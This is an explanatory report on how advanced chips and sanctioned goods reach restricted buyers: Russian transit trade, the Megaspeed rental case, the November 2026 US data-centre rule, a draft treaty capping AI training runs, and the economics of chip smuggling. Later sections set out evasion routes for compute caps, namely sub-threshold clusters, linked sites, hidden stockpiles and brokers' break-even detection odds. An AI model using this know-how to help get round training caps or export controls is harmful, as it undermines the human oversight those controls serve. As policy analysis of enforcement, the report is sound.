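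The EU also blacklisted individual companies in third countries and sent an envoy to press their governments. From March 2024 it required exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a contract term forbidding resale to Russia. A supplier can stop selling to a buyer that breaks this term, but only if it learns of the resale.

Since June 2023 the EU has also had the power to stop exports of particular goods to a whole country if other measures fail. Its member governments must all agree to use it. The European Commission did not propose using it until February 2026, when it called for a ban on sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. The EU had good reasons to hesitate. The measure punishes honest Kyrgyz importers along with smugglers, and it could make Kyrgyzstan more dependent on Russia. Traders can also move to another country within months.

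Some recent reports suggest that traders change routes under pressure. According to The Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions*, the trade through Armenia slowed in 2025 and almost stopped, largely because Armenia was seeking closer relations with the United States. But shipments of some high-priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased that year, according to the same outlet's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*. The evidence for both claims is thin, but together they fit the earlier pattern of rerouting.

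The transit countries mostly deny that they help Russia evade sanctions. Turkey's government says it joins only UN sanctions but will not let others use its territory to get around Western ones. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Berlin in September 2023 that his country would follow the sanctions regime. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan can also point out that goods move between them and Russia without customs checks at the border under a customs union that predates the war. China rejects the controls themselves. Its embassy in Washington told Gerut that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and harming global supply chains.

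The customs union is an obstacle to enforcement, but these governments were probably slow to look for other ways to stop the trade because it brought in money. In 2022 the extra imports from advanced economies equalled 8 to 11 per cent of the output of Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Most of that value passed through to the Russian buyers, but local traders, warehouses and banks earned something on each shipment. The trade was very large for a country the size of Kyrgyzstan, though small for the EU and Russia.

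## Megaspeed and the renting of chips abroad

A Chinese company that wants to use advanced Nvidia chips without an American licence can have them smuggled into China or rent them in another country. Smuggling breaks American law and usually requires false papers. Rented chips stay in the country named on the paperwork, and until November 2026 much of this rental business appeared to be lawful.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, rented 32 racks of servers containing about 2,300 Nvidia chips from an Indonesian company, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. The chips are Blackwells, the generation after the H100. By the performance figures that American regulators use, the racks equal about 5,200 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed,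 they could perform about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without any of the chips entering China.

A sender can still put pressure on the data centre's owner, who will probably want more American chips and spare parts. But a customer can download a finished model in hours or days, and switching off the machines afterwards will not get it back.

### How the American rules left renting open

In November 2023 the United States began to require a licence for sending advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" that is headquartered in China or whose parent company is. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips,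 partly because new data centres there served Chinese customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant, among other things, to limit China's access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule, but it warned data centres and their suppliers about training AI models for Chinese companies. The department considered such work a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial work for Chinese customers still seemed to be allowed.

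The announcement also raised doubts about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad could now buy chips without a licence. The lawyers writing for Mondaq thought they could not. Others evidently acted as though the subsidiaries could, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped on that basis in the following year. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance to settle the matter. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed and covered Chinese-owned companies in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had, and suppliers could keep servicing them.

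After the guidance, a Chinese company could still rent chips from a provider that was not Chinese-owned. Who owned a provider therefore mattered a great deal, and the ownership of the largest provider in Southeast Asia was already in dispute.

### Megaspeed's owners and its missing chips

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that it was incorporated in September 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, though most accounts give 2023 as its founding year. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that it emerged from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors.

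When Megaspeed changed its name, its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who was a director of Megaspeed until November 2023. That month a new company called Swiftdata took over all the shares. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in 2026 found an interior design firm there. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that studies illicit networks, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia has denied this, reportedly saying that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China.

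Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. That came to about 136,000 processors, more than half of them Blackwell chips, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia cited by Thairath. If half were B200s, a common Blackwell model, and the rest were H100s, they would equal about 220,000 H100s in capacity, more than forty times what INF Tech rented. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was one of Megaspeed's main customers.

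Investigators want to know where all these processors are. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that American officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's imports exceeded the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

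The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the chips went to China. Some may be in Indonesia, in data centres that Megaspeed has not disclosed, or in a warehouse until a building is ready. But Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per processor, so 10,000 idle processors would tie up around $340 million. A company with a harmless explanation should be able to show inspectors where the chips are. Nvidia told reporters that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

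The missing chips are a separate matter from the rentals to Alibaba. Megaspeed broke a rule in force since 2022 if it sent chips to China without a licence, but if it only rented chips in Malaysia to Alibaba, it did what many other providers were doing openly.

### From investigation to blacklist

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. Yet the United States did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began.

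By then Megaspeed was part of a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia reinstated him on the day Megaspeed was blacklisted. Members of Congress and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. It had put off blacklisting more than 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, because the government wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. Diplomatic aims had also delayed a penalty in the Halkbank case.

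The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four affiliates in Southeast Asia and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, allegedly for buying Nvidia servers. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the official reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that these companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not have to prove that anyone had diverted a chip. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to check its compliance and make an inventory of its processors.

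Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, objected that the listing lacked a footnote, used for some Chinese companies, that extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission therefore probably matters only for less powerful chips.

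### What Singapore enforces

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation in February 2025 into whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. They found that Alice Huang had knowingly given the police inaccurate information, and Singapore gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed was still open in late November 2026.

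In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly naming Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. Two months later, Singapore's trade ministry and customs service advised companies to take active steps to comply with foreign controls on advanced chips. But Prime Minister Wong's remark that "We do not enforce America's export controls" still describes the legal position.

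Wong also said that his government had "no control, no visibility" over chips that companies buy through Singapore and use elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*. Singapore does track the chips in its own data centres and has offered to help the United States check them. The offer is credible because American inspectors had already examined goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025, as The Straits Times reports.

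But an inspection in Singapore will not find a server in Malaysia. Singapore could examine Megaspeed's company records, Malaysia and Indonesia could inspect its machines, and the United States could demand sales records from Nvidia. No government had all the information, and the governments did not share everything they had. Wong said the United States had provided only some of what Singapore requested.

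### Malaysia and the business of hosting

Malaysia has the chips on its territory, so it can enforce more than Singapore can. In July 2025 it began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, which made it an offence under Malaysian law to re-export them secretly. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026, shortly before a new American rule appeared, that data centres would have to disclose the processors they import and the power they use.

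Inspectors could compare the number of chips a data centre has imported with the power it uses. Ten thousand working H100s need around 14 megawatts, including cooling. If a data centre had imported 10,000 chips but was using only two or three megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. An inspector could then ask to count them. This check might find smuggled chips, but it would not stop a data centre from renting to Chinese customers.

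Malaysia has little economic reason to forbid those rentals. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, estimated in January 2025 that the country had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. That was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said that much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. A host country earns money from construction, land and electricity even if the customers and the chips are foreign, though a finished data centre creates few permanent jobs.

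Singapore has different interests. It welcomes Chinese investment, which Wong credits with creating jobs, but most of the AI chips billed to companies there never enter the country. He thought Singapore could manage some loss of transshipment business but was more worried about whether its own companies and data centres could still get chips, as The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports. This gives the United States considerable influence, because protecting the transshipment business would put Singapore's own chip supply at risk for little income.

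### The rule of November 2026

The new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know is giving Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The same limit applies to computing power for companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Commerce officials will consider each application individually.

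The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 330 B200s. That is enough for a substantial training run, but one far smaller than the largest. INF Tech's racks come to nearly seven times the threshold.

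The threshold covers all of a data centre's restricted customers together. Suppose a Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s rents 500 to a game developer in Shanghai and 300 to a Singapore start-up with a parent company in Beijing. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the company's suppliers need a licence to send it more chips. Moving some of the chips to another building would not remove this requirement, because data centres that share computing work over a network count as one.

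Chip sellers must now find out who rents from the data centres they supply. They must get the results of each data centre's customer checks, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, officials will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Renting through an intermediary also counts. So does training a model for a Chinese company under another customer's name, as Holland & Knight explain. Sellers must warn buyers that they will need permission if they later start serving restricted customers above the threshold.

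Banks that issue letters of credit have similar duties, and they had some success in restraining trade with Russia. But a seller earns money from each sale, so it may not want to look closely at the buyer. Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had known who its client was. Megaspeed called itself an Nvidia partner. Its ownership was still unclear after two years of investigation, so a questionnaire might not have revealed much.

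The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their transactions each month. When it reviews an application, the Commerce Department will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with the United States, according to The National Law Review. The department has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A host government that wants chips for its own companies therefore has a reason to cooperate.

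### Early objections and remaining gaps

The Commerce Department maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, requiring a licence to send chips to a Malaysian data centre if a Chinese company had indirectly bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. The department has advised companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a retroactive ban. The criticism has some merit, because the department had let the business grow for years and in 2025 declined to enforce a rule that would have limited it. But the phrase "for an entity" can reasonably cover chips that a Chinese company pays for through someone else. If Alibaba's subsidiary did finance servers for Megaspeed, the United States might argue that the sale was illegal even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

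Singapore's concern about its own companies is also reasonable. Microsoft can send new chips to a data centre in Singapore without a country licence, but a local competitor has to apply for one. American law firms have mostly warned about the amount of paperwork. Industry and foreign governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so more objections should follow.

A Chinese company could still use several unlinked data centres, each just below the threshold. That would work for answering users' questions, because each request can go to a different data centre, but training one large model usually requires the machines to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as other AI, so officials could not verify a claim to the exemption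 without knowing what the machines are doing.

Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face restrictions on future American exports. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand. It matters less to one that is content to rent out its existing chips until they wear out, because such a company, like the Chinese refineries that buy Iranian oil, needs little from the United States.

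The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. According to Patel, ByteDance was already among the largest customers of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google in early 2025. There is a sound reason to treat data centres in the United States differently, since American officials can monitor them more easily than foreign ones and order them to stop. But a Malaysian company that turns away a Chinese customer may lose the business to an American one, and the Malaysian government may suspect that the rule also serves to protect American companies.

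## A draft treaty capping AI training, and the states outside it

A training cap would apply to American AI developers as well as Chinese ones, unlike the American controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and believe that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. No government has adopted the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist today.

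### The limits in the draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the Council would track chips and coordinate inspections. The limits depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule for members |
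|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

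The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, to allow for improvements in training methods. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

### What would happen to a state that stayed out

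Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a state outside the treaty. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to send that state other chips made with reasonably modern methods, such as those in almost any recent phone. The coalition could therefore put pressure even on a country with no AI industry. Members could expect approval when they bought AI chips from one another, which would give a government that wants chips a reason to join.

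An outsider could still rent computing power inside a member state. Remote access of this kind was the main gap in the American controls on China, which try to keep computing power away from particular users. Under the draft treaty it would be one of the safer arrangements, because the draft restricts what anyone does with computing power, and inspectors could watch the rented machines. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban these rentals if necessary.

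The draft also forbids members to fund prohibited research, host it or supply chips for it. This covers a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate machines in a third. Each member would have to stop the part of the work done on its territory. A state outside the treaty could still offer the project whatever the members had withdrawn.

Article XII allows members to respond with "Protective Actions" against both members and non-members. These include sabotage by hacking, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A state would need credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

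The legal case for using force against an outsider is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind an outsider. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A 1,000-chip data centre training a fairly ordinary model could therefore become a target, although the requirement of proportionality should protect it.

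A member could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

### Whether states would tolerate a compute haven

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that states which regulate AI strictly would not let another state become a compute haven. They would fear harm from unsafe models trained there and resent losing business to a country that had avoided the cost of regulation. They could respond by withholding chips, since the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

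Belfield's proposed agreement would let states import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found their AI regulation adequate. Its members would probably be American allies and not include China. Belfield expects some resistance from countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but lacked effective regulation when he wrote.

These are good reasons to oppose a haven, but states may have stronger reasons to tolerate one. The United States, for example, tolerated much of Dubai's trade with Iran because it valued the UAE's ports and air bases. A government would be less likely to make that trade-off if it believed a single project could endanger its own population. Belfield's argument therefore depends on how widely governments share that belief.

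He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated. That is true for a company that has to keep up with its competitors, but a haven serving a project that only wants to exceed a fixed cap could use old chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would keep old chips useful for longer because it restricts research on faster ones. The old chips would still wear out, usually within several years.

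### How much leakage the cap can tolerate

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its full speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Sixteen of them, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach the cap in

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about five years.

The margin disappears quickly when the same calculation is done for larger numbers of chips. The last column gives the time for a training run a hundred times larger, a size that Belfield describes as a common trigger for extra government scrutiny in 2024.

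| H100s outside monitoring | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 5,200 (the capacity INF Tech rented in Indonesia) | 6 days | 18 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |

The figures ignore the limits of the network between chips, which would make the last row unattainable in practice. But 660,000 chips is a realistic number, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. If inspectors found 99.8 per cent of 660,000 chips, the remaining 1,320 could still reach the cap in about three weeks.

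Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips instead of five, because they assume that the chips run at half their full speed and use less precise numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. Sixteen chips would reach the limit on further training of older models, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, even sooner, in six months at the slower speed used in the table.

The American licence threshold of November 2026, about 758 H100s, would be far too high for enforcing a treaty cap at 10<sup>24</sup>. A data centre just below the threshold could reach the cap in 38 days. The threshold may suit a policy of slowing Chinese companies down, but governments enforcing the cap would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

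AI data centers are difficult to find at the size where they begin to matter. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, which needs only about 1.4 megawatts. Treaty members would have to report such sites and admit inspectors. In a state that had not joined, the coalition would have to rely on satellites, sales records and informants.

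A project could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together. If the connections between sites caused no delay, 63 groups of 16 H100s could reach the cap in 29 days, using about $32 million worth of chips. Slow connections would lengthen the run considerably. The draft counts linked groups as a single cluster, so members would have to declare them, but inspectors would first have to find the link.

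In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to cooperate. But if such states held enough untracked chips, he thinks tracking could become infeasible, even if the great majority of the world's chips were supervised. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty, so his paper is not an independent check on it. Still, the calculation supports his point that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total.

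### How better algorithms reduce the chips needed

A cap measured in FLOP limits how much computation is used to train a model, not what the finished model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that a certain model needs 1,000 H100s for 29 days. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then after four years a project could train an equally capable model in the same time with

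1,000 ÷ 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 12 chips,

which is fewer than the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, the number would fall to about 17 after a single year.

The technical body could lower the limits in response, subject to a veto by either Council member. But each reduction would require finding smaller groups of chips, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The estimates of progress come from years when researchers could experiment freely, so even an imperfectly enforced ban should slow progress.

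Third parties could undermine a research ban in ways that customs officers cannot detect. Barnett notes that researchers might move to states that are hard to monitor. Any method they published there would help projects everywhere, including any that already had hidden chips. But relatively few people can advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff. Foreign governments would probably notice if many of the best known disappeared into one country.

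### Accumulating cost and a single breach

Trade sanctions can work even when some trade gets through, because they harm the target for as long as they last. Russia, for example, had to manage without about half of the restricted imports that sanctions cut off. The states imposing sanctions can also tighten their controls the following year.

A training cap does not offer the same partial success, because a project that gets enough chips can finish its model, and later enforcement cannot undo that. If a project needs 1,000 chips, blocking 95 per cent of its intended supply delays it only if the remaining 5 per cent comes to fewer than 1,000.

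A finished model is a set of files. Barnett reports that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even a state that deleted every copy could not prove it, because nobody yet knows how to verify such a deletion.

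The closest precedent among the sanctions cases is A. Q. Khan's sale of nuclear technology to Iran. But Iran still had to build and run thousands of centrifuges, which took years and gave other states time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and many people credit it with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired the weapons, as did North Korea, which left. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence would fail with even one such exception.

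Breaking the cap would not by itself create a superintelligence, however. A model trained with slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would probably be weaker than many existing models, which the treaty would still allow people to use. The irreversible harm would come from a much larger run, or from a smaller one that used greatly improved methods. In the table, 1,000 chips need eight years for a run a hundred times the cap, so the coalition would have a long time to find them. A compute haven with hundreds of thousands of connected chips would finish the same run in days, leaving the coalition only that long to find it.

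Even a small first breach could damage the treaty. Other governments might conclude that the coalition could not enforce its limit, and leave it before their rivals did. They would also have to guess how capable the secret model was, and the state hosting the project would have little reason to tell them the truth.

### China as an enforcer

The strongest reply to these worries is that China would be in the coalition. China has helped keep Iran, North Korea and Russia supplied, and no other country outside the American alliance system could help a sanctioned AI project as much. Membership would also give the Chinese government a reason to search its own territory for the smuggled chips. Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring their allies into such an agreement.

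China's record on past sanctions only partly supports this hope. It enforced much of the ban on North Korean exports for a time, but later did little to stop the coal trade. China would have a much more direct interest in an AI cap if its leaders believed a forbidden model could threaten China itself. If they signed mainly to hold back American companies, they might tolerate a useful project in a friendly country.

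The consensus rule would let either China or the United States obstruct enforcement by refusing to approve an inspection, a budget or a new head of the technical body, much as disagreements in the Security Council have left its sanctions committees without chairs. The draft reduces this danger by having both countries run their own monitoring and receive all the technical body's data. It would also let a member impose sanctions or take Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review any Protective Action afterwards. A veto could therefore weaken the common institutions without stopping the other country from monitoring compliance, but it might leave the two countries acting against each other's partners.

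Allies might not follow as reliably as the plan requires. Barnett warns that the approach would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, or if more of them stopped siding clearly with either power. Russia is a concern because it has already protected North Korea in return for ammunition. Since the Cold War, American allies have also tended to sell more to countries under American sanctions. Joining the treaty would legally oblige them not to make such sales, but governments would still have to enforce this on their own firms.

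### How far control of chipmaking would help

The small number of chipmakers gives the plan a firmer basis, at least for chips not yet sold. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. China has its own growing chip industry, but as a treaty member China would have to open that industry to monitoring. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not.

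The existing American controls rely on the same concentrated industry, and chips have still got past them. Investigators could not tell from Nvidia's sales records where all of Megaspeed's processors had gone. The treaty would improve on those controls by tracking chips after the sale and by requiring China, the main destination for smuggled chips, to help enforce the limits. It would be much less effective against chips that had disappeared before it took effect.

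Such a hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, if the coalition kept replacements from reaching it. But even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's range, the stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to keep its usefulness from growing, and chips do not normally fail that fast. Controlling new production would therefore contain the problem only if the research ban also worked reasonably well.

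Governments could also stockpile chips before a cap took effect. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might do this to keep some unmonitored capacity. Unless export controls stopped them, they could buy the chips openly while the great powers were still negotiating. He recommends that governments start locating chips now, limit direct sales to small buyers, and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead.

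## What a third party would gain and lose by serving a sanctioned AI project

No sanctioned AI project has existed, so nobody has observed what a third party would earn by serving one. The estimates below are original calculations that apply 2026 prices for smuggled chips and rented computing power to a hypothetical project that wants to break a training cap. A chip broker, a cloud operator, a host government or a patron state could help such a project. A broker or an operator mainly weighs the profit against the penalty. A government also considers its trade and its citizens' safety, and a patron state may have motives other than money.

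### A chip broker's odds

Suppose that a broker gains *G* if a deal goes undetected and loses *L* if the authorities catch it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the broker's average result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Busting therefore pays when

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives both the original and the resale price for two reported deals in Nvidia chips smuggled into China. In the larger deal, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. In the smaller one, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. If the larger broker paid the original price and risked only the goods, the break-even chance was

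50 ÷ (50 + 180) ≈ 22%.

A fine of four times the goods' value would add $720 million to the loss and cut the break-even chance to 5 per cent.

| What the broker loses if caught | Bought for $180 million, sold for $230 million | Bought for $50 million, sold for $103 million |
|---|---|---|
| The goods | 22% | 51% |
| The goods and a fine of twice their value | 8% | 26% |
| The goods and a fine of four times their value | 5% | 17% |

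Freight, bribes and false papers would reduce the gain, so the true figures are somewhat lower. A broker who accepts the larger deal's 28 per cent margin presumably thinks the chance of losing the goods is well under 22 per cent.

The maximum American fine for an export control violation is currently twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that this was not enough to deter violators (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). At the same hearing, he suggested that fines could start at four times the value, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. A bill with that multiple was already before the House (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025), and a House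 committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2025). Higher fines were still pending in September (CSIS, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, 2026).

Whether the increase would matter depends on how often smugglers are caught, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing capacity is detected, with a middle estimate of 25 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 25 per cent, the larger deal would lose money even without a fine. The smaller deal would barely make a profit under the current maximum fine and would lose money under the proposed one. At 10 per cent, the smaller deal would make a profit in every row of the table.

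### Detection without punishment

The formula applies only if a broker who is caught loses the goods, but investigators often discover a deal long after the chips have arrived. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. By then the broker has been paid, and only a penalty can make the deal a loss. The deal then pays if *p* is less than *G* divided by the fine. With a fourfold fine of $200 million, the smaller deal breaks even at a detection chance of about 26 per cent instead of 17. With no fine, the deal pays even if detection is certain.

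A government that will not prosecute therefore does more for a broker than a government that is bad at finding smugglers. Suppose that investigators and journalists uncover a quarter of all deals, but that courts punish only a fifth of the brokers involved. The chance of punishment is then

0.25 × 0.2 = 5%,

which is low enough for even the larger, thin-margin deal to break even under a fourfold fine.

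Local law explains some of the gap. Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Singapore had no ban on exporting the chips to China and had to rely on fraud charges. Taiwan had no ban either, but in 2026 it announced controls of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwan's maximum fine would be about $92,500, or 0.04 per cent of the price in the larger deal. The five-year prison term is a much better deterrent if the person who arranged the deal is in Taiwan.

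American law allows up to 20 years in prison, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. No plausible profit would compensate most people for that, so a broker who lives in the United States, or often travels to countries that extradite suspects there, faces a much larger *L* than the table suggests. A broker who stays in a country that refuses extradition may face an *L* near zero. Fines also deter some violators much more than others. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million over transactions worth about $126 million, which is the full penalty of twice their value, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials*. A fine like that threatens a company with factories, customers and a share price to protect, but a shell company with an empty bank account can close without paying.

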